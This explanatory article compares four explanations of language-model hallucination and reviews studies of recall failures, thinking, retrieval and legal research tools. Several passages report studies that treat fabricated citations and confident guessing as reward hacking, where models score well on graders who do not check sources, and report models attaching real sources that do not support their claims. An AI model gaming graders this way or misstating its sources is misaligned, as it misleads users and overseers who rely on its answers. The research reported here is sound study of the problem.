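# Why language models hallucinate: competing explanations and the fixes each one implies

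## What hallucination is, and four explanations of it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It writes by choosing a word from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. They seldom get facts wrong that many documents repeat, but on less common matters they sometimes state falsehoods in the same tone as everything else they write. Researchers call these plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations.

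In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

"Confidently" can describe the wording of an answer or the probability the model assigns to it. The three replies were confident in wording, since each named a date without a hedge. But a model that names a different date each time probably doesn't assign a high probability to any of them. Other hallucinations are confident in both senses, with the model assigning a probability above 95% to a wrong answer. These are harder to catch because a filter that discards low-probability answers lets them through.

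Some false outputs instead come from training text, which contains myths, conspiracy theories and plain mistakes that a model can repeat. These are usually called imitative falsehoods. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) lists TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that tests for them. Cleaner training text would remove a copied myth but do little about Kalai's birthday, since presumably no document ever gave it as 3 July.

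A model can also misread a document the user has supplied, for instance by giving the wrong delivery date when summarizing a contract that states it. This is a failure of faithfulness to a source, whereas the birthday answer is a failure of factuality, or agreement with the world. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme case in which the prompt itself contains the answer. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. The researchers attribute the error partly to models processing text as chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters.

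Researchers and practitioners use the term "hallucination" more loosely than these distinctions suggest. Müller and colleagues cite an audit of 103 research papers and a survey of 171 practitioners that found the definition shifting. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) counts logical contradictions as well as factual errors. Hallucination rates from different papers therefore do not always measure the same thing.

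### From training text to an answer

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The probability it gives a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, and training adjusts the model to make real passages more probable. Nobody labels the passages true or false. The model learns from sentences about birthdays that a date follows "was born on", how people write dates, and the birthdays of people whose birthdays come up often. If Kalai's birthday is absent from the training text, the model still has to assign probabilities to the next word, and it favors dates because they follow "was born on" in the text it has seen.

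Pretraining produces a base model, and base models tend to be well calibrated. A predictor is calibrated when the probabilities it states or assigns match how often the predicted things turn out true. For example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues explain that pretraining pushes models toward calibration because, if a model's probabilities were systematically too high on one group of texts, scaling them down would improve its predictions. A fully trained model should therefore no longer have this error.

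A calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose the base model has no information about Kalai's birthday and assigns equal probability to each of 365 dates. It is perfectly calibrated, but when it outputs a date, that date is wrong 364 times in 365.

Developers next turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it to imitate example answers, then to produce the kind of answer people prefer when comparing two, and then, by reinforcement learning, to produce answers that earn a reward. At this stage a model can learn abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Post-training can also worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate after pretraining but matched it less well after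 reinforcement learning. Users don't see these probabilities. Müller and colleagues point out that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities, and that the wording of an answer may not convey it.

When a user asks a question, a procedure called decoding picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Top-k decoding draws at random from the k most probable words, and top-p (or nucleus) decoding from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to p. A further setting, the temperature τ, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives each candidate word i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of that word is

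pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The effect of temperature on the birthday answer depends on what the model has learned. Suppose each date is a single word, and the model puts 40% probability on the right date and spreads the other 60% evenly over the remaining 364. At temperature 1, it answers correctly 40% of the time. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the right date to about 99%. If the model instead gives all 365 dates equal probability, the chance of a correct answer is 1 in 365 at every temperature.

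In the last step, evaluation and selection, developers run candidate models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and use the scores to decide what to keep and release. A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Its error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, is about a third of o4-mini's, but o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy.

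### The four explanations

The most familiar explanation is that the fact is missing. If Kalai's birthday was not in a model's training data, or the model failed to store it, the model has no correct answer to give and produces the one that looks most likely. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) calls this the dominant view of invented references and says it implies that fabrication should depend only on how hard a reference is to produce. Larger models, wider training data and retrieval (fetching documents for the model to answer from) should then fix the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) list 2023 studies by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues among the earlier accounts of errors on rare facts. Researchers have often attributed such errors to limits of memorization. Calderon and colleagues distinguish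 two kinds of failure. In an encoding failure, the model never stored the fact, which calls for more data or a bigger model. In a recall failure, the model stored the fact but does not produce it when asked, and they suggest better post-training as the remedy.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the training objective. Their argument also starts from facts that the model cannot work out, but it adds that a good predictor of text has to behave as though it could. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model trained on a finite sample of text cannot tell a true unfamiliar date from a false one. If the model is calibrated, it must assign some probability to the false dates, and how much depends on how many such facts appear exactly once in the training data. The proof does not depend on the design of the network or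 on errors in the data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, extend the analysis to training text that contains many abstentions. They conclude that even clean data with many examples of "I don't know" would not stop a base model from hallucinating. The fix therefore has to come from post-training that moves the model away from pure prediction.

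Kalai and Vempala acknowledge a limit to this explanation. They find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly, and they expect references to books and articles to be such facts, but invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The *Nature* paper suggests that neural networks may be poorly suited to storing titles, which is a different cause from the one in the theorem.

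A third group of researchers looks at decoding. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that top-p sampling applies the same randomness to every word, and so mixes up names or makes up details in places where only one word is right. On this view, the model may well give the correct date the highest probability, but sampling picks another. Later words then build on the error, because decoding does not revise earlier words. The remedy is less random decoding, and Lee and colleagues propose a method that reduces the randomness as a sentence proceeds. Others doubt that less randomness is always safer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against high temperatures, but also lists the repetitive output of overly greedy methods as a form of hallucination. *Toward Epistemic Stability*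 (2026) observes that when a model's associations are missing or incorrect, a lower temperature makes its answers more repeatable but no more accurate, which would apply when no date is clearly the most probable.

The incentive explanation addresses why DeepSeek-V3 answered even though it was allowed not to. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. Developers who choose models by accuracy therefore unintentionally favor those that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same criticism to training, because the human ratings used in preference training often favor a confident, fluent answer over a hedged one. Naboulsi tests the same idea as reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in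 for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. For example, an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who does not look it up. The implied fix is to score a wrong answer below an abstention.

### What each explanation is an answer to

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing three questions: how false answers arise, why the model gives one when it could abstain, and why the problem persists despite so much effort to correct it.

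A missing fact explains why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one, since a person who has never heard Kalai's birthday says they don't know it. The statistics of pretraining explain why a base model fills the gap with a date. They explain little about why an assistant still does this after post-training meant to stop it. Decoding helps explain how errors arise but hardly explains the failure to abstain, except where "I don't know" was a likely reply that happened not to be sampled. Incentives help explain why models don't abstain and why hallucinations persist, but not where the false dates come from. Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin of hallucinations to pretraining and their persistence to scoring.

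This also seems to narrow the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. Müller and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Both can be right, because Xu and colleagues require a correct output every time, while the lookup model abstains on almost everything. Neither argument establishes how much abstention users would accept.

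The table lists what each explanation predicts on its own. Several of these predictions are inferences from the explanations rather than explicit claims by their proponents.

| Explanation | If someone supplies the facts | If decoding changes | If post-training is absent | If abstention earns a reward | Recommended fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Errors fall steeply | Little change | Little change, as the stored facts are nearly the same | No new right answers; errors fall only if the model can detect its gaps | More data, larger models, retrieval |
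| Pretraining on finite text | Errors fall on those facts and continue on other rare ones | Little change where no answer stands out | Errors stay at or above the statistical floor, with good calibration | Errors fall, and the model departs from pure text prediction | Post-training that teaches abstention |
| Decoding goes wrong | Errors fall, but random slips remain | Errors fall sharply when randomness does | No change under greedy decoding | Little change in the answers the model still gives | Less random choice of words |
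| Training and benchmarks pay for guesses | Errors fall on those facts; guessing continues elsewhere | Little change | Fewer confident guesses | Errors fall sharply with no new knowledge | Scores and rewards that make a wrong answer worse than none |

The prediction about post-training is the least certain. Benchmark scores influence the choice of data and network design as well as post-training, so a base model is not wholly free of the incentives described in the fourth explanation.

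### Changing one factor at a time

To tell the explanations apart, an experiment has to change one factor and hold the others fixed. Decoding is the easiest to isolate. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that the rule for picking words can change the hallucination rate while the underlying model stays the same. Researchers can supply facts by putting a document in the prompt. Post-training is harder to isolate because it alters several things at once.

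In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects confident errors. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions, using greedy decoding to remove randomness from word choice. They counted wrong answers to which the model had assigned an average probability of at least 95% per word. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and post-training multiplied the number by 10 to 35. Post-training also worsened calibration. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.017 to 0.264.

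The post-trained models also received their questions in a chat format, while the base models received a text to complete. Huang and colleagues therefore reran three of the post-trained models on the plain text. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 after post-training with the chat format and 864 without it. For LLaMA-3-8B the counts were 18, 637 and 108. The paper concludes that changes inside the model account for most of the increase, but its counts support that only weakly. Without the chat format, about half of the increase remains in Mistral-7B, about a third in Qwen3-8B and about a seventh in LLaMA-3-8B. Post-training does raise confident errors at least fourfold in all three models, but the question format matters a good deal more than the paper's summary suggests.

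Even a clean comparison of this kind does not show which part of post-training is responsible. Naboulsi compared models at four stages of training, and he says his design cannot show that rewards cause fabrication, because a model that has only become better at following instructions might also supply a reference whenever asked for one. He writes that an experiment would have to change the reward itself during training to settle the question.

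## Facts a model has stored but fails to recall

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to produce it. Researchers usually took the 2023 studies of rare facts by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues as a sign that models lack the capacity to store such facts. Calderon and colleagues built a test to tell the two cases apart.

### A test for stored facts

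Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To check whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers show it the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. In a second version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question. The article was very likely in the model's pretraining data, so the excerpt recreates the context in which the fact appeared.

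To check whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, and two "reverse" questions ask which band Paterson formed. Each pair has one formal and one conversational wording. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. A model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is

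g = c / (c + i),

and the model passes when g is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that use the article. They count it as known only if the model passes all four questions that don't. They also repeat these four questions with "thinking", meaning that the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table shows the results for seven of them as percentages of facts. Gemma3 is a family of smaller Google models. Their sizes are given in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

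| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure, even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly | Known with thinking, though not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
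| Gemma3-4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26% and 34% of all facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Thinking reduces these figures to 11% and 12%. Even with thinking, recall failures outnumber encoding failures about seven to one in Gemini-3-Pro and three to one in GPT-5.

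Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four of the others. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently of the others, would encode 99% of facts and know 66%, close to the published figures. Real results are presumably less independent, since a model that gets one wording right will often get the other right too. Still, a user who asks a single question will see fewer failures than the gap suggests. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 83% of the facts it has encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%.

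Most of Gemini-3-Pro's trouble with rare facts arises in recall. The model encodes 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. The small Gemma3 models, however, are much less likely to encode rare facts than popular ones. The older explanation may therefore have been right for weaker models and become less accurate as models grew.

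Scaling appears to improve both how many facts the Gemma3 models store and how well they recall them. In Calderon and colleagues' table, Gemma3-1B directly recalls about 6% of the facts it has encoded, Gemma3-4B about 24% and Gemma3-27B about 47%. Calderon and colleagues nonetheless conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the bigger models mainly because those models have stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

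### Errors on facts the model gets right elsewhere

A model can also answer a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated the errors a model makes because it lacks a fact from those it makes even though it has stored the fact. They put trivia questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and collected six answers to each question. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none was. They set aside questions with one to five right answers.

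They then asked the known questions again under altered prompts. In the mildest, they asked for "entirely factual and precise" answers, and the models got 4% to 12% of the known facts wrong. In the harshest, they put three wrong answers to other questions before the known question, which raised the error rate to between 11% and 24%. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but named the Arctic fox when asked to be factual.

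These rates are probably somewhat too high. The knowledge test gave the models three worked examples and the mild prompt gave only one, so the number of examples changed along with the instruction. The researchers also required an exact match within a very short answer, so a synonym counted as an error. In a later study, they filtered out synonyms and near matches, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent hallucinations, although they describe the filter as deliberately harsh.

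Simhi and colleagues next tried adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 1% to 3% of the errors on missing ones. Part of this difference comes from how they chose the questions, since the model had already answered every "known" question correctly under another prompt. Still, the result shows that rewording a prompt rarely helps with a fact the model never produces.

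In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is uncertain when it gives a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. They studied seven models, including versions trained to follow instructions. They kept the six-answer test but used two new prompts, one in which a child asks for help with a school project and another, containing typing errors, in which two students named Alice and Bob prepare for a test. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first word, the gap between that probability and the second most likely word's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

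Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts lay above the threshold. The label "high certainty" overstates some of them, because the threshold for the base version of Mistral-7B was a probability of only 0.5. About 20% of that model's errors exceeded 0.5 under the child prompt. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% exceeded 0.9. The researchers note that this fits OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. Gemma-2-27B was at least as certain of its errors as the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

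These errors do not seem to be random noise, because the same ones recur. Of the confident errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on one set of trivia questions under either prompt, 27% appeared under both, while random samples of its errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. Simhi and colleagues tried three filters that withhold answers when the model's certainty is low, and all of them let a notable share of these errors through. Confident errors on known facts are uncommon overall, though. Combining the 2025 range with the 2024 error rates for the Alice and Bob prompt gives somewhere between 0.4% and 6% of known questions.

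### Knowing two facts and failing to compare them

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for the same kind of failure in stronger models. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules out one of them. The model has to name the scientist who fits the whole description. For example, it might have to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein when the description ends by stating that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. They also asked about the final fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model had stored it.

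Across 2,925 questions and eight model settings, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two people when given the facts, but they often failed to retrieve the right fact and apply it unprompted.

Ignorance accounts for only some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Knowledge still helped a great deal, since Claude's error rate was 40% when it got at least one of the separate questions wrong. Across the eight settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it made an error, and both wrongly in at most 5.5%.

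Hu and colleagues propose that common associations from pretraining override the decisive fact, so that "special relativity" brings up Einstein despite the "not". Their experiment separates knowing a fact in isolation from using it in a comparison, but it doesn't show that associations are the cause. They had no access to the training data or the models' internal workings, and they describe their evidence as behavioral. One of their checks also counts against the simplest version of the idea, which is that models favor familiar names. If that were true, models would err more when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but they erred less in those cases in all eight settings. The researchers suggest that the associations link particular people to particular awards, institutions or fields, but they did not measure how often such links occur in training text.

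A companion test of 500 everyday choices does not test recall, because the prompt states everything the model needs. A typical question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Walking is the wrong answer because it leaves the car at home. Four models answered between 3.6% and 36.4% of the questions incorrectly. These are failures of reasoning more than of factual knowledge, and they suggest that models would still make some errors with perfect recall.

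### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking helps models recall facts, such as a bassist's name, even when the question requires no step-by-step reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. In Gemini-3-Pro, thinking added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. In GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

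Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the cause using models whose thinking can be switched on and off, which keeps the stored facts the same. In their main experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash, they replaced the model's intermediate text with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. A single "Let me think." helped less. The model apparently uses the extra words for further computation, regardless of their meaning. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy improved up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler and then declined.

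The content of the thinking also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, it answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly answered Birendra when given its own list of the first nine kings.

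Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to these related facts. They base this conclusion on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. For a user who gets one answer, extra computation may matter more. Ordinary thinking reached 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on the other set, so the filler alone seems to have produced over three quarters of the gain.

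The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false, and its final answer is then less likely to be correct. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each stretch of thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. A hard question could cause both false facts and a wrong answer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate with true ones and fitted a line with a slope of about 0.85, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. This is only weak evidence that false facts lead to wrong answers, because sampling noise in the success rates can also flatten such a line.

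More thinking does not always help in practice. In the scientist test, a higher thinking setting cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2 improved only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Training may matter more than the length of thinking. In Gemma3 models, which had no special training for thinking, a prompt to think step by step made a correct answer more likely to appear at least once in eight attempts but less likely to appear consistently. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default, even models trained to reason do not recall facts as well as they can. Telling these models to think step by step improved their recall, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Ma and Hewitt also report that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can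 teach models to recall better.

### What a correct answer proves

All these studies treat a correct answer given elsewhere as evidence that the model has stored the fact. This evidence is weaker the more easily the model could have reached the answer another way.

Multiple-choice questions give the weakest evidence that a model has stored a fact it fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions are no harder than direct ones when the model can pick from a list, and concluded that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. One of their questions asks which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and offers Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that knows Grant and Kerr belonged to Friends Again can rule them out and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other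 two. A model may therefore choose the right answer by using related facts, or an association too weak to count as knowledge.

Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. A model that picks dates at random has a 24% chance of hitting someone's birthday at least once in 100 attempts, so success at pass@100 does not show that the model had stored the date. Comparing answers with and without thinking is more informative because luck helps both, but thinking could also help by producing more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues tested this and found that, in models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, which more varied guessing would not do.

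Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six to an open question, which is hard to achieve by luck unless there are few possible answers. Completing a Wikipedia passage is also hard to do by luck, and Calderon and colleagues removed facts that were easy to guess from the preceding text. But completion may show only that the model has memorized a run of words, just as a person can know the next line of a song and be unable to answer a question about it. "Encoded" in this sense means that the information is somewhere in the model, which is less than most people mean by knowing a fact.

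A correct answer elsewhere does not prove that a model has stored a fact in usable form. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it hard to attribute most errors on Wikipedia facts to missing information. Frontier models almost always complete the passages correctly, and the facts that thinking helps them recall are mostly ones they can complete.

### Scale, data and the missing "I don't know"

Storing more facts of this kind would do little for the strongest models, since GPT-5 fails to encode only 4% of them. Scaling could still help by improving recall, as it did in the Gemma3 family. More data could help too if it states known facts in new ways. Calderon and colleagues mention adding generated questions and answers to the pretraining text, so that a fact appears in more than one form and direction. Thinking works without retraining, but it uses extra computation on every question, and to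 use it only when needed, a model would have to detect that direct recall had failed. Retrieval supplies the fact whether or not the model has stored it.

WikiProfile covers relatively prominent facts, each supported by an encyclopedia article. Most people's birthdays have no such article, and the missing-fact explanation still applies to them. The recall studies reduce the range of errors that explanation can account for, but they don't refute it.

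These experiments also leave open why a model answers instead of saying that it can't remember, as a person with a name on the tip of their tongue usually does. Calderon and colleagues told the models to reply only with the answer, and excluded any "I don't know" from grading. Hu and colleagues offered two names and counted any other reply as an error. Neither experiment could show whether the models would have abstained if given the chance.

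The Alice and Bob prompt comes closest to testing a reason for guessing, because it states that a guess is better than a blank. In the 2024 study, it produced between 0.3 and 2.7 points more errors on known facts than the request to be factual did. But it also contained typing errors and described a hard test, so the increase can't be attributed to the reward for guessing. A model that fails to recall a fact behaves much like one that never stored it, giving a plausible wrong answer instead of the right one. To abstain, it needs some internal sign that recall has failed, and for the confident errors, the probability of the answer does not provide that sign.

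## What web search and retrieval fix and what they leave

Retrieval should help whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but can't recall it. If missing knowledge were the only cause of hallucination, a model with the right document in its prompt would not hallucinate.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Engineers call the usual setup retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a question about the year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. Without retrieval, a model asked about an obscure case may give a plausible but wrong year. With retrieval, the system first turns the question into a search, either by keyword or by embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It ranks the documents that match best, often extracts the most relevant passages, and puts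 them into the prompt with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with citations. Chatbots with web search work much the same way, except that the model writes the search terms and chooses which results to open.

The search can return the wrong document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool from LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name.

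The document can also be on the right topic but lack the information needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country Ali lives in and a document stating that he lives in Paris, which could be in France or Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Finally, the model can misuse a document that contains the answer. The Thomson Reuters tool Ask Practical Law AI produced an answer saying that courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws. The Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022, and all three articles the tool cited discuss the reversal.

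A better search engine or a larger database can help when the model retrieves the wrong document or one that lacks the necessary information, but not when it misreads the right document. If information is missing, a model that detects the gap could also report it instead of answering.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much web search helps when models write long answers with citations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One medical question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer. After the first answer, a second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

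To check answers in the first three domains, a program extracts individual claims and their citations, then searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, assesses whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues checked up to five claims per answer in 100 conversations per domain. For coding, they checked each whole response for nonexistent packages, functions and installation commands. Two people labeled over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, and the judge model's labels matched theirs on 97% of references and 88% of content.

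The resulting hallucination rate is a share of checked claims, or of responses for coding tasks, not of questions. It is stricter than a count of falsehoods because a true statement fails if the cited source supports only part of it. The judge also rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645 instead of 644.

The table shows the rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

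| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding.

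For research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference and content failures separately. With search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap because a claim whose reference fails also seems to count as a content failure. The judge's instructions state this rule for legal cases, and the total hallucination rates for research questions are nearly identical to the content rates. Subtracting the reference rate from the content rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them. This share fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5, but only from 46% to 45% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

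Web search nearly eliminated invented references, but about half of the real ones still did not support the claims they were attached to. Search gave GPT-5.2-thinking more real references, and the share of those that failed to support the claim fell from 64% to 48%.

A search result displays a paper's title and authors, so a model with search no longer has to make them up, and reference errors fall steeply, as the missing-fact explanation predicts. If missing knowledge were the only cause of hallucination, content errors should fall just as steeply once the model has found the right paper, but they fall less.

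However, the tested models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. In some cases, the model probably had little more than a title and an abstract. This would explain why it could not describe the paper's details correctly, but not why it described them anyway instead of keeping to the abstract or saying that it had not read the full text.

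Fan and colleagues also found that hallucination rates rose over the course of a conversation in the three domains with citations. For seven models tested on research questions without search, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. The researchers suggest that models build on their earlier mistakes, which remain in the prompt. Retrieval adds better text to the prompt but does not remove these mistakes.

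### Legal research tools with a case-law database

Legal research should suit retrieval well, because publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hold large, curated databases of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". To test this kind of claim, Magesh and colleagues put 202 preregistered legal questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. The questions covered general legal research, rules that vary by place or time, false premises and simple facts about cases. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

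Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Of the two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of the questions, and it answered only about 20% accurately.

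The tools failed in different ways. In Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers and reasoning errors to 28%. In Westlaw's tool, poor retrieval contributed to 20% and reasoning errors to 61%. For example, one answer from Westlaw's tool said that in *Robers v. United States* the Supreme Court had treated a lender's receipt of collateral as the return of part of the loan money, but the court had ruled the opposite. These percentages are estimates, since a hallucination could have several causes and the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages had reached the model. Even so, a better search would leave many of Westlaw's errors in place.

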